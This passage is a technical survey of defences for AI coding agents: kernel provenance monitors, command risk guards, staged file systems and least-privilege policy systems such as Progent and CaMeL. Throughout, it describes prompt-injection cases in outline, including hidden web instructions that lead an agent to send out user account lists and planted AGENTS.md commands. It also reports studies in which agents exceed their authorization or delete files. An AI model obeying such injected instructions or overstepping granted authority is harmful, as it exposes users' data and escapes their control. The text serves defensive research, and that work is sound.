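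AgentSight captures effects by recording new processes, opened files and network connections. It builds a process tree, and a filter in the kernel discards events from processes other than the agent and its descendants.

A program outside the kernel then looks for three signs that an event belongs to a model response:

- **Ancestry:** the process descends from the agent.
- **Time:** the event follows the response within a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds.
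- **Arguments:** a filename, address or command in the response also appears in the system call.

In the `npm test` example, all three signs would point to the same response for the start of the test run, because the response contains the command and a descendant of the agent runs it almost immediately. The coverage upload is harder to link to a response. It might come 40 seconds later and go to a host that isn't in the response, which leaves ancestry as the only evidence. The latest response is the obvious candidate if the agent waits for each tool to finish, but there may be several candidates if several subagents are working at once. The AgentSight paper gives no rule for choosing when the signs conflict.

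Finally, AgentSight writes the joined events to a log and prompts a second language model to assess it as a security analyst would. That model returns an explanation and a confidence score. It runs asynchronously to avoid delaying the agent, so the action may be over before the assessment arrives.

Zheng and colleagues measured AgentSight's overhead by running Claude Code on three tasks, three times each with AgentSight and three times without. AgentSight added 3.4% to the time for studying a code repository, 4.9% for writing code and 0.4% for compiling a project, a mean of 2.9%. Three runs are few for differences this small. When Bühler and colleagues timed their own monitoring tools over ten runs per condition, the median run was faster with monitoring in 8 of 12 comparisons, because agents vary so much from run to run.

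The main security test was an indirect prompt injection. Zheng and colleagues told an agent to download and build a C project whose README file pointed to a web page with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server, as if this were part of the build. AgentSight recorded 521 events, from the page request to the upload, and merged them into 37. The second model gave the trace a high attack score and flagged the actions as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal.

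AgentSight also traced wasted effort in two other cases. One agent kept repeating a web search with the same invalid arguments, and six coding agents working as a team delayed each other by locking files. These cases show that the joined record can help diagnose problems. They do not show how often AgentSight misses attacks or raises false alarms, because Zheng and colleagues did not report results for comparable harmless builds.

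AgentSight has since become a maintained tool. The documentation for one release, eunomia-bpf's *agentsight 1.0.29*, lists Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI among the agents AgentSight can observe without changes to their code.

### When the effect is late or comes from another process

Suppose a user asks an agent to schedule a nightly backup. The agent writes a script and adds an entry to the machine's schedule, then exits. That night `cron`, the system's scheduler, starts a shell that runs the script and connects to a storage service.

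None of AgentSight's three signs works well here. The shell descends from `cron`, not from the agent. The connection comes hours after the model response, far outside the half-second window. The script's name may match, but another program could have replaced the file since the agent wrote it. A wider window would not help much, because the kernel filter has already discarded the shell's events as unrelated to the agent.

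The method can also fail without a delay. An agent can ask a service that is already running, such as one that manages containers, to start a program immediately. The new process then descends from the service.

### How AgentLoupe passes labels on

*AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) labels files and processes with the interaction they belong to, so nobody has to infer the link afterwards. It also reads model traffic at the encryption library. When it recognizes a new, independent prompt, it gives the sending thread a new number, which serves as the label. It recognizes prompts by searching for keywords near the start of the message, because an eBPF program has only 512 bytes of stack memory and can't parse a whole conversation.

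The label then passes on at fixed points. A new process inherits its parent's label. A labeled process that writes a file passes its label to the file, and a process that later opens or executes the file receives it. Network connections between processes can carry labels in the same way. For the nightly backup, with an interaction labeled 41, the rules would work like this:

| Event | What receives label 41 |
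|---|---|
| The agent sends the user's request to its model | The agent's thread |
| The agent writes the script and the schedule entry | Both files |
| `cron` opens the schedule that night | `cron` |
| `cron` starts a shell | The shell |
| The shell runs the script, which connects to the storage service | The connection |

An investigator who starts from the connection can look up label 41 and find the prompt. This works despite the delay and the change of process, as long as AgentLoupe covers every handoff between the prompt and the connection.

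Bao and colleagues tested a malicious version of this case, in which the scheduled script gave an outsider remote control of the machine. AgentLoupe produced 165 log entries covering five model interactions and linked the later connection to the interaction that had created the script. A language model that analyzed the trace rated the threat at level 5 with a confidence of 0.95.

In the second case, one session wrote a planted instruction into `AGENTS.md`, which coding agents load as standing instructions when they start. An independent session later read the file and ran the planted command in response to an ordinary question. AgentLoupe gave the second session's prompt its own label and linked it to the earlier one, so the two requests stayed separate but an investigator could follow the connection. This case produced 126 log entries, and the analysis rated it level 5 with a confidence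 of 0.90.

Bao and colleagues argue that AgentSight would fail to link system events to the request in both cases. That follows from AgentSight's design, but they list a direct comparison on such cases as future work.

They did compare overhead on one machine, averaging five runs per task:

| Task | AgentSight | AgentLoupe without label passing | AgentLoupe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Studying a repository | 4.5% | 1.7% | 4.5% |
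| Writing code | 2.5% | 3.1% | 8.0% |
| Compiling | 1.7% | −0.1% | 7.7% |

Passing labels accounts for essentially all of the overhead in compilation, which makes many system calls and requires few responses from the model.

### Labels that spread too far

In the backup example, `cron` ends up with label 41. If the inheritance rule has no exceptions, every job that `cron` starts afterwards also gets the label, including jobs that were set up before the agent. Security researchers call this dependency explosion. *HADES* (2024), a paper on detecting attacks in company networks, traces it to long-running processes, where a conservative monitor treats each input as a cause of every later output. Suppose a service reads one labeled file and then handles 1,000 requests, only one of which uses the file's contents. All 1,000 outputs get the label, although 999 of them don't depend on the file.

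AgentLoupe limits how far labels spread. Each independent prompt starts a new label, an older label can't replace a newer one, and labels from one session can't overwrite those of another. AgentLoupe keeps blocked label transfers in the log as cross-references. These rules help with agents, which send prompts regularly, but not with a scheduler that never sends any. Where the rules don't help, users can exclude noisy paths or set labels to expire.

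Expiry can break the delayed links that labels are meant to preserve. If a monitor for agents used a one-hour limit, the backup script would lose its label before its first run. *Marlin* (2024), a system for detecting attacks in records of this kind, also removes tags after a set time or number of steps, and describes the choice of limits as a balance between detection and overhead.

A more precise remedy is to track data inside each program, so that only outputs derived from the labeled input receive the label. According to the survey *Threat Detection and Investigation with System-level Provenance Graphs* (2020), this slows programs by a factor of 2 to 10 or more, a large slowdown for a developer's machine.

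Bao and colleagues have not measured how often AgentLoupe creates a false link or misses a real one, so an investigator can use a label as a lead but can't say how likely it is to be right.

### Agent-Warden and its narrower question

Agent-Warden, by Cui and colleagues, marks processes and files that an agent has influenced. It doesn't read prompts, and the mark doesn't identify which interaction was responsible. The mark spreads from a parent process to its child, from a process to a file it writes, from a file to a process that reads it, and from a child back to its parent when the child exits.

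Agent-Warden's read and write rules are stricter than AgentLoupe's. They apply only after an operation has succeeded and transferred some data, whereas AgentLoupe passes a label on when a process opens a file, even if the process then reads nothing. Agent-Warden's exit rule is deliberately loose. It marks the parent whether or not the parent used anything the child produced, so that tracking continues through helper processes that live for only a few milliseconds.

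Cui and colleagues built two versions. The first works on older kernels and keeps the marks in a table indexed by process number. Linux reuses these numbers, so this version has to delete old entries carefully to avoid confusing a new process with an old one. The second attaches each mark to the kernel's own record of the process or file, and the kernel removes the mark along with the record.

In the test scenario, an agent's script wrote a file, another process renamed it, and an independent program then read it. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 30 runs for each version on each of two processor types, or 120 runs in total. Cui and colleagues checked every graph by hand. The result is good evidence that the rules work reliably on this scenario, but all 120 runs used the same predefined chain, so it doesn't show how Agent-Warden would perform on others.

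The overhead depended more on the machine than on the version. Both versions added 3.5% on an ARM processor. On a faster x86 processor they added 0.2% and 1.1%, both less than the variation between rounds. The workload ran process and file operations in rapid succession, without waiting for a model.

Agent-Warden's marks on files exist only in memory, so they disappear if the machine restarts or the kernel discards its cached record of the file. It also doesn't cover network connections or some less common ways of reading and writing files. For the nightly backup, it could link the script to the agent if the mark survived until night, but it would not record the upload.

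### How the three systems compare

| | AgentSight | AgentLoupe | Agent-Warden |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it links | A model response to events among the agent's descendants | A model interaction to later processes, files and connections | The agent as a whole to later processes and files |
| Basis of the link | Ancestry, timing and matching text | A numbered label | A mark without a number |
| When it can act | After the event, by reporting | After the event, by reporting | After the event, by reporting |
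| Functional test | Three case studies | Two case studies | One scripted scenario, 120 runs |
| Overhead in its own tests | 0.4–4.9% | 4.5–8.0% | 0.2–3.5% |

The overhead figures aren't directly comparable because they come from different machines and workloads. The choice of system depends more on the kind of link an investigator needs. AgentSight is enough for effects that follow a response quickly, but AgentLoupe is the only one of the three designed to trace a delayed effect back to a particular prompt.

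None of the three blocks anything, although kernel labels can support blocking. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to enforce policies that an operator or agent installs beforehand. For example, a process that reads a file of secrets acquires a label, and the kernel can then refuse to let it connect to an outside host. Over-labeling is more serious with blocking, because a false link stops legitimate work instead of adding a misleading line to a log.

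### How much kernel evidence improves detection

AgentSpy doesn't link system events to requests. Its rules apply to single system calls, which is enough to flag an action like reading a private key, because few coding tasks require it. When Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy on malicious add-ons, it missed 4 of 18 attacks and raised no alerts in the 32 runs without an attack. Measuring detection rates requires many harmful and harmless runs, and with so few here, the true false alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%.

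In a larger study, *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, King, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded 4,047 harmless and malicious agent sessions, running each in its own container with a tracer on its system calls. They gave ten detectors the application's record, the kernel's record, or both. The table shows average scores for some types of attack, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

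| Type of attack | Application record | Kernel record | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying secrets into a log | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Reading credentials directly | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.98 |
| Planting references in retrieved text | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Manipulating the agent's preferences | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.83 |

The kernel record is most useful when a tool does something that never appears in the conversation, and the application record when an attack changes only text. When the test attacks came from a family absent from the training data, seven of the ten detectors still did best with both records. The highest score, 0.922, came from a fine-tuned language model given only the kernel record.

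These detectors also had no links between individual events and requests. Each received a summary of the whole session after it ended, and King and colleagues leave linking events to single tool calls as an open problem. Much of the benefit of combining the records to detect whether a session contained an attack seems to be available without the kind of link that AgentSight and AgentLoupe build. An investigator still needs that link to find out which request caused the harm.

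The way King and colleagues labeled sessions may favor the kernel record. They counted a session as malicious only if the attack left a specified trace in the evidence, and for 70 of the 141 attack designs that trace consisted entirely of system calls. An attack that didn't leave its specified trace could not count as one the kernel record missed.

Some detectors also learned patterns specific to the agent they were trained on. When King and colleagues tested on sessions from a different agent, one detector fell to 0.66, mainly because Claude Code always writes temporary files and the other agent often doesn't. Three other detectors stayed above 0.84.

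The monitor's rules also need to suit agents. The default rules of Falco, a widely used security monitor for Linux, scored about 0.57 on these sessions. AgentSpy also runs on Falco, but uses rules written for agents.

### A link is not proof of cause

An investigator may use a link to decide which agent, or which person's request, was responsible for some damage. A false link can therefore do more harm than a missing one, as Wong and Chen (2026) point out in *ExecWeave*. Their system searches a window of at most three seconds for the process that carried out a declared command. If exactly one observed process fits, ExecWeave records a link and marks it as inferred and non-causal. If several fit, it records no link.

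In the paper's tests, ExecWeave made no link when several processes fit a command, while a version that always chose the nearest process created false links. But when the true process was missing from the record and one similar process remained, ExecWeave wrongly linked the command to that process, so a link to a single candidate is less reliable when the record may be incomplete.

ExecWeave's portable collector takes snapshots at intervals instead of responding to events, so its record often has gaps. With snapshots every 20 milliseconds, it detected a process lasting about 16 milliseconds in 18 of 30 runs, and with snapshots every half second, it detected the process in none of 30. It also increased the running time of workloads that create many files and processes by 62% to 409%. Hooks that run at every event, such as eBPF's, avoid these gaps for the events they cover.

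Even a complete record shows only that one event could have influenced another. A process that reads a marked file and then writes another may have ignored the first file's contents. One way to test a suspected cause is to change it and run the task again. *Agent libOS* (2026) cites AttriGuard, a system that uses such replays to infer whether a tool call came from the user's intent or from untrusted material. If the call disappears when the replay leaves out a suspicious web page, the page probably prompted it. Agents vary between runs, though, so a single replay is weak evidence.

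Even proof of what caused an action wouldn't establish that the user wanted the result. Wang and colleagues distinguish what influenced an action from what supports it, and give the example of a false item in an agent's memory, which can cause an action without justifying it. In the backup example, an investigator can use label 41 to find the right prompt, but someone still has to read it and judge whether the upload was part of the request.

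### Remote effects and captured prompts

Links and labels, like other local evidence, stop at the network connection. In the PocketOS case, a monitor like AgentSight could have linked the agent's command to a connection with Railway, but not to the loss of the backups on Railway's servers.

Linking events to requests also requires storing the requests. Captured conversations can contain source code, passwords and the contents of private files, so the monitoring log becomes a valuable target. A probe on a shared encryption library can also read other programs' traffic unless the monitor filters it out. AgentSight and AgentLoupe pass what they collect to a second language model, which may belong to another company.

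Wong and Chen reduce the exposure by keeping the log on the local machine and, for the agent frameworks they support, storing only metadata by default. Agent-Warden avoids the exposure by never reading the conversation, but an investigator can't tell from its log what the user asked for.

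## Can a guard work out a call's effects before it runs?

Kernel monitors record effects as they happen, which is too late for a guard that must approve a call before it runs. The guard can add likely effects to its record beforehand by analyzing the command or the tool's code, using a profile of the tool's behavior in earlier tests, or running the call on a copy and inspecting the changes.

Suppose a user asks an agent to free disk space, and the agent proposes `rm -r build/old`, which deletes the folder `old` and everything in it. The command string doesn't show that `build` is a link to a folder elsewhere on the machine that the whole team shares, or that `old` holds the only copies of past releases.

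### Analyzing the command

A program can parse a shell command without running it, as ToolRosetta does to recover a tool's name and arguments. Predicting effects also requires a description of what each command does. *Caruca* (2025), a paper on producing such descriptions automatically, gives `rm` as an example. With a single path, `rm` succeeds only if the path leads to an ordinary file, and it fails if the path leads to a directory or to nothing. Adding `-r` changes this, so a complete description has to cover flags too. The analyzer Shseer uses these descriptions to trace a script's effects on the file system and find cases where it might accidentally delete a system directory.

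Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a guard that estimates risk without a full model of the effects. It rewrites the command in a standard form, parses it and computes four scores between 0 and 1, which it combines in a weighted sum:

score = *w*₁*s*<sub>command</sub> + *w*₂*s*<sub>path</sub> + *w*₃*s*<sub>pattern</sub> + *w*₄*s*<sub>structure</sub>

The scores cover the kind of command, the paths it touches, known dangerous patterns and the command's structure. The guard allows commands scoring below a lower threshold and blocks those scoring above an upper one. A language model judges the commands in between, unless one signal is strong enough to justify blocking without the model.

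For `rm -r build/old`, the path is the most useful evidence. CARE looks up links in the file system, so it could find that this path leads outside the project. But it doesn't receive the user's request, so it can't determine whether the user wanted the shared folder cleaned. Someone could also change the link after the check but before the deletion, a problem that Liu and colleagues leave to other protections.

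On a test set balanced between dangerous and harmless commands, CARE blocked 0.91% of the harmless ones and had an F1 score of 85.64%, which implies that it missed about 24% of the dangerous ones. It took 2.32 milliseconds per command on average. Without the language model, it took 0.34 milliseconds and had almost the same F1 score (84.99%). With that faster version, the harm rate was still 37% when the researchers executed model-written attack commands in a container.

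### Why exact prediction is impossible

The agent might instead run `./clean.sh`, a script that works out which folder to delete as it runs. The guard then has to analyze a program, and Rice's theorem (1953) limits how well it can do that. Under the theorem, no procedure can decide for every program whether its behavior has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

No analyzer can always determine whether a script will delete a file. If one could, it could also determine whether any given calculation finishes, because a script that performs the calculation and then deletes a file will delete the file only if the calculation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine this for every calculation.

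An analyzer can still give correct answers for many scripts if it may answer "possibly" for the rest. A guard that must never miss a deletion has to treat "possibly" as "yes", which is called over-approximation. Let *E*(*p*, *x*) be the effects of running tool *p* with arguments *x*, and let *A*(*p*) be the list of effects that the analysis produces. The analysis is safe if

*E*(*p*, *x*) ⊆ *A*(*p*) for every *x*.

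If the guard allows the tool only when the policy permits every effect in *A*(*p*), no forbidden effect can occur. But *A*(*p*) covers every possible argument, not just the ones in a given call, and may include effects that can never happen, so the guard will reject some harmless calls.

### Sandboxes inside the tool

Some tools write text to whatever path the agent gives them. Static analysis, which examines code without running it, can show that such a tool writes files but not where the next call will write. If a policy permits writing only in the project folder, a guard relying on this analysis has to reject every call to the tool, including those that would obey the policy.

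A team at Brown University proposes a way around this. Adam, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Practically-Secure Tools for AI Agents*, combine static analysis with small sandboxes that the tool's developer puts around each operation that has an effect. It works as follows:

1. An analyzer examines the tool's code and produces a synopsis, a short list of its possible effects. In the paper's example, a file-writing tool also sends usage statistics over the network, which its description doesn't mention but the synopsis does.
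2. The developer wraps operations such as file writes in sandboxes that accept rules for each call.
3. The analyzer checks that no operation with an effect is left unwrapped and that the tool's code can't alter the rules.
4. When the agent calls the tool, the program around the agent compares the synopsis with the user's policy. If it allows the call, it sends the rules along with the arguments, and the sandbox applies them once the actual path is known.

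A tool with no outside effects needs no sandbox. The program can allow it under any policy on the basis of the synopsis alone.

Adam and colleagues tested a prototype by replaying saved agent sessions. The sessions covered three scenarios, each with an acceptable version and one that broke the policy.

| Protection | Acceptable sessions allowed | Violations blocked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
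| One sandbox with fixed rules | 2 of 3 | 1 of 3 |
| Static analysis alone | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Static analysis and sandboxes in the tool | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

Static analysis alone blocked an acceptable session because it couldn't rule out a write to the wrong folder. The combined design avoided that error, but the test covered only six sessions, all chosen by the designers, so it is only a demonstration. The prototype also relied on having the correct policy for each prompt, and writing that policy may be the harder part.

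The design requires tool developers to change their code. For a tool on someone else's server, the user would also need proof that the server runs the code the analyzer examined. The prototype covers tools written in Rust. Adam and colleagues expect more false rejections for Python and JavaScript, which are harder to analyze.

A deletion tool built this way could have the rule "delete only inside the project". Its sandbox would block the deletion of `build/old`, as long as it resolved the link before comparing the path with the rule. If the agent uses a general shell tool, the static analysis does not cover the shell command itself. The prototype therefore does a trial run of shell commands under a utility called `try`, which keeps all file changes temporary until the command exits and then checks them against the policy.

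### Comparing a tool's description with its behavior

ToolGuardian, by Ravindran and Deochake, builds a profile of each tool before an agent uses it. The profile starts with the tool's description, which may be wrong, and adds evidence from system calls, a mock run with simulated outside services and, if available, the source code. ToolGuardian turns this evidence into short statements that a policy can refer to. For example, if a PDF converter's description mentions no network access but the converter contacts an outside server during the mock run, ToolGuardian would record the fact `effect_mismatch(T, undeclared_network_access)`, where `T` is the tool.

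Separate rules, rather than a mismatch alone, determine whether ToolGuardian rejects the tool, restricts it, issues a warning or admits it freely. For example, a rule might reject any tool that can both run shell commands and use the network. When an agent later calls an admitted tool, ToolGuardian applies the rules to the tool's profile and facts about the task, such as whether the task permits network access. The rules are written in a logic language, so the same facts always lead to the same decision and an auditor can trace which rule produced it.

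A breakdown of the decisions on the 16 test tools shows what each kind of evidence contributed.

| Evidence available | Malicious tools rejected | Harmless tools rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Description | 5 of 8 | 5 of 8 |
| Description and system calls | 5 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| The above and a mock run | 6 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| The above and source code | 7 of 8 | 2 of 8 |

One of the two harmless tools that ToolGuardian rejected after analyzing the source code was a terminal controller. The analysis counted its ability to run programs and capture the screen as a risk, though these are legitimate features of such a tool. ToolGuardian also never admitted a harmless tool without restrictions, which makes the zeros in the last column less impressive.

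This comparison can catch a tool whose behavior doesn't match its description, but it doesn't help with `rm -r build/old`, because `rm` does exactly what its documentation describes. A `clean_builds` tool described as removing only temporary files might produce a mismatch, but only if the mock project contained a link like the one in the real project. Ravindran and Deochake acknowledge that a mock run can miss behavior it doesn't trigger.

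*AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) scans the arguments of each call instead of using a profile of the tool. It extracts all the text from the arguments, including nested text, and compares it with 22 patterns in seven categories, such as database attacks, sensitive files and personal data. It then applies any policies the operator has written, and allows the call, blocks it or holds it for human review.

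Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a test set and 6 of 500 harmless calls (1.2%), with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. All six false alarms were database queries with an "or" condition. The attacks fell into much the same categories as Aegis's patterns, so the perfect score is weak evidence that it would block unfamiliar ones.

None of the 22 patterns covers ordinary file deletion, so `rm -r build/old` would probably pass. An operator could add a policy against `rm`, but that policy would also stop the agent from deleting its own temporary files. Aegis scans the call, not the tool, so it can't detect the altered tools that ToolGuardian was built to catch.

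### Running the call on a copy

The 2001 position paper that named the semantic gap also proposed a way to avoid predicting an input's effects. When a suspicious input such as a network packet arrived, the system would first send it to a clone of the virtual machine and observe whether anything crashed. The clone is isolated, so even a destructive test would leave the original unharmed. The main practical concern was delaying harmless inputs while the clone was tested. The paper therefore suggested uses such as checking email for viruses, where the order of messages matters little.

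Recent systems for agents often use staged execution, in which the command runs once and its changes are held in a separate layer until someone commits or discards them. Committing applies the recorded changes without rerunning the command, since a script could behave differently the second time.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), Zhong, Liao and colleagues studied 290 public reports of agents misusing files, then built a staged file system called YoloFS. Of the 207 reports that described actual harm or a working attack, 39% involved deletion. Where the outcome was known, 40% of cases were unrecoverable. In 52 of the 290 reports, a contributing cause was a filter that checked the command string without determining the command's effect.

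When `rm -r build/old` runs under YoloFS, the files disappear from the agent's view but stay on the disk. YoloFS adds each deletion to a journal and takes a snapshot after the command. The agent receives a list of the changes and can go back to an earlier snapshot. At the end of the session, the user reviews the remaining changes and commits or aborts them. The agent can't commit its own changes.

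The list would include the team's old releases, so the user could abort before losing anything. The user might find out sooner, because in the paper's tests YoloFS asked for permission when a command reached outside the project. It is also easier to judge a permission request for a path than one for a long shell command.

Zhong and colleagues tested YoloFS with Claude Code on 11 tasks in which a routine command had a hidden destructive effect, such as a code checker that deleted source files. The agent noticed and reversed the damage in eight tasks. In the other three, it considered the changes normal, though the user could still reject them. In one of these, a deployment script copied the source code to another folder and then deleted the original. The agent had an accurate list of effects and still misjudged them, so a trial run doesn't remove the need for judgement.

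On 112 routine file tasks, YoloFS needed 0.4 user interactions per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone, with similar success rates (99% and 98%). Staging can reduce interruptions because the user no longer has to approve each reversible change in advance.

*Cordon* stages a whole task instead of a single command. Local changes go into a shadow copy, and outgoing actions such as messages wait in an outbox. A validation step then checks them together before anything takes effect. In one test, a cleanup command stayed inside a permitted folder but would have deleted more files than the policy allowed, so Cordon discarded the deletions. A limit like this might stop `rm -r build/old` if the folder holds many files, but it could also stop an agent from clearing a large cache.

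Cordon stopped the violation in all 45 of its test workflows, while simplified versions of existing defenses stopped it in 14. Every workflow contained a violation, so the result doesn't show how often Cordon would hold up harmless work. On two standard sets of ordinary tasks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it.

### What staged and reversible execution cost

A system can also let changes take effect immediately and keep what it needs to undo them. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for a sandbox and a remote database together. It saves the sandbox's files and running processes between tool calls, copying only what has changed. A proxy rewrites each database update so that it first saves the affected rows. To undo a series of updates, the proxy restores the saved rows in reverse order.

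| System | When changes take effect | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| YoloFS | After the user commits them | File reads and writes within 2% of normal speed, and 3.5 seconds to commit over 100,000 files |
| Cordon | After validation and any approval | 22.7% more time per task when every request was approved, including the wait |
| Planarian | At once, with a way to undo them | 1–3% more time per task |
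| Fault-tolerant sandboxing | At once, with a way to undo them | 14.5%, or 1.8 seconds per operation |

The last row comes from *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* (2025), which argues that the delay is acceptable if it avoids damage to a production system. These systems ran different tasks on different machines, so the table gives only a rough comparison of their overhead.

Planarian adds little delay, partly because it takes snapshots while the agent waits for its model to respond. On the same system administration tasks, it increased running time by 1%, while saving a full copy each time increased it by 20%. Cordon's extra time includes the wait for approvals. When it rejected risky actions instead of waiting for approval, the average task took 7.5% less time than without Cordon, because many runs ended early.

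Ordinary version control undoes changes less reliably. In Cordon's tests of failed agent runs, two common Git commands left a median of 73 differences in the files, mainly because Git doesn't restore files it isn't tracking. Cordon left none and took a median of 4 milliseconds to roll back.

### Messages, payments and other remote effects

A trial run needs a copy of whatever the call will change. An agent's operator can copy a project folder, but not a bank or a customer's inbox. A simulated bank can return a plausible reply, but the real bank might respond differently.

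Some remote actions have a compensating action, a later call that reverses them. As *Fault-Tolerant Sandboxing for AI Coding Agents* points out, restoring local files can't withdraw a web request, but a second request can shut down a cloud server the agent started by mistake. A message is harder to reverse because the recipient may already have read it. A refund is a new payment, which may need the payee's cooperation and won't reverse anything that happened in the meantime.

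Planarian blocks any remote call that it can't make reversible. This is safe but restrictive, since the prototype can reverse only database operations. Even with those, someone else could read the changed rows before the agent undoes the changes. Guo and colleagues exclude this by assuming that other users' activity doesn't affect the data.

Holding an action back avoids the need to reverse it. Cordon's outbox suits messages because a reviewer can read the text and check the recipient before it is sent. Delay is more of a problem when the agent needs a reply, such as a booking reference, to continue. Cordon also gives each outgoing action a fixed key so that recovery after a crash doesn't send it twice, which addresses the cause of the double payments in ACRFence's tests.

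Information can also leak during the trial. If a command reads a password and sends it to an outside server, discarding the command's file changes afterwards won't undo the leak, so the trial needs its own limits. YoloFS can ask the user before a command reads a sensitive file, and Cordon blocks network access from commands unless the tool has declared that it needs the network.

Holding a call for review doesn't always make its effect clear. If a request like the `volumeDelete` call in the PocketOS case were held in an outbox, a reviewer would have more time than the guard but no more information.

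## Can agents be restricted so that there is less to interpret?

Restricting an agent's credentials limits in advance what it can affect, so a monitor has less to interpret about each action. In the PocketOS case, if the only token the agent could reach had worked only in a test environment, nobody would have needed to find out what the volume held.

Computer scientists formalized this idea in the 1970s as the principle of least privilege, which gives a user or program only the permissions its job requires. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) argues that the principle is harder to apply to agents because permissions that are harmless separately can be harmful in combination, like the steps of an exfiltration chain. An agent that can't read a secret may still be able to approve someone else's access to it.

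### Authority used and authority granted

Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, argue that restrictions are necessary because training can't make a model's actions safe. Harmful text is harmful whoever asked for it, so a model can learn to recognize it and refuse. The harm in an action lies in the relation between the authority it uses and the authority the user granted. If auth(*a*) is the authority that action *a* uses and *A* is the authority granted, the action oversteps when

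auth(*a*) ⊈ *A*.

The command `delete_user(7731)` is the same text whether the user wanted that account deleted or a stranger's web page asked for it. Li and Zhao therefore want a check outside the model, where tool calls run, that compares each action with the permissions granted and the source of the instruction behind it.

In one cited study, a model trained to resist prompt injection carried out hidden requests to delete an account 78% of the time, while the original model refused. In another, with no attacker involved, frontier models used only the privileges a task needed in fewer than 15% of requests. Narrow tools tend to require more arguments, such as a folder or an account, so the broadest tool is often the easiest to call.

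*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) also found that agents often exceeded their authorization. In 91 matched pairs of tasks, they did so 17.9% of the time when it caused direct harm and 20.8% when it didn't, but the difference was not statistically significant. A test that counted only harmful outcomes would have missed many of these cases.

Comparing auth(*a*) with *A* is difficult because users seldom spell out *A*. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The user has delegated authority for those tasks without stating what they are. Li and Zhao list the specification of authority as their first open problem, which concedes much of this objection. They are right that a model has no access to the unstated part of a grant, but neither does an external check until somebody writes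 it down.

Least privilege therefore moves some of the interpretation from the action to the request. This is still an improvement in one respect, because a person or a model can set the limits before the agent reads anything an attacker could have written, and other people can inspect those limits.

### Progent's rules over tools and arguments

Suppose a user asks an agent to summarize `notes.txt` and email the summary to Dana. Someone has hidden an instruction in the notes to email them to a different address. Progent, the system that Shi and colleagues built, restricts the agent with rules over tool names and arguments. In simplified notation, a policy for this task could be:

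```
allow read_file   when path = "notes.txt"
allow send_email  when to = "dana@example.com"
```

Progent checks every call against the policy before the call runs. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow it, and Progent blocks any call that matches no rule. It would block the email to the other address even if the agent were fully following the hidden instruction. The agent would receive an error message and could still email Dana.

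A language model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* is a narrowing if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

A solver, a program that settles logical questions of this kind exactly, checks each proposed change. A change that only narrows the set of allowed calls takes effect automatically. Any other change counts as an expansion and needs approval. Shi and colleagues prove that the set can't grow without approval.

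In the example of Alice's email, the first policy allows only a search for that email. The to-do list includes posting a summary of recent mail to Slack, so the model proposes adding tools to read mail and post messages. An instruction hidden in one of the recent emails might then lead the model to propose adding `send_email`. The solver can establish that both changes expand the policy, but not that the user would want only the first, so an approver still has to judge that.

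Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o running the agent and writing the policies. On AgentDojo, the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, with little or no loss in the share of user tasks completed. This test simulated a careless user by approving every policy expansion, so the result depends on how well GPT-4o wrote the policies and doesn't test the guarantee. The attack success rate was 2.5% when the first policy stayed fixed throughout, and zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so the reviewer's workload was small.

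*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on policies being correct and complete. They also depend on tools doing what their names and arguments suggest, because Progent checks only the name and arguments of each call. If `send_email` secretly copies each message to another company, the call to email Dana still satisfies the rule.

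On ASB, a benchmark with ten agent scenarios, Progent reduced attack success from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the remaining attacks succeeded because the model allowed attackers' tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of harmless tools and seemed relevant to the task. Shi and colleagues think a person would also struggle to tell such tools apart without knowing in advance which ones to trust. When they wrote rules by hand with that knowledge, no attack succeeded.

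Even the narrowest workable policy also allows some harm. The hidden instruction could cause the agent to write a false summary, and the rules would still allow the agent to send it to Dana.

### CaMeL's separation of control from data

Progent checks an argument's value but not where the value came from. CaMeL, a design that Google DeepMind published in 2025, tracks both. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, describe how it splits the work between two language models. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program, without seeing any of the data the program will handle. A quarantined model processes untrusted text but has no tools. For the notes, the program might be:

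```
notes = read_file("notes.txt")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarize these notes", notes)
send_email("dana@example.com", summary)
```

An interpreter runs the program and makes the tool calls. The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, where it can change the summary but can't add a second email. In a longer program, untrusted data could also determine which branch runs, but the privileged model would already have written every branch.

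This separation doesn't protect the arguments. Suppose the user had asked the agent to email "the project lead named in the notes". The program would get the address from the notes, and an attacker who could edit them could redirect the email without changing the program. CaMeL therefore labels every value with its sources and with who may read it, and a value computed from others inherits their restrictions. Before each tool call, a policy written as a Python function checks the labels. One policy might require a recipient's address to come from the user or a trusted address book. Another might block private notes from being sent to anyone who isn't on their list of readers.

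Because the whole program exists before any tool runs, software can also check it in advance. CaMeLoT does this for rules about order, such as requiring the incident team's approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. It assumes a loop may run any number of times, so it can reject some safe programs. However, it finds violations before the agent has done anything that needs undoing.

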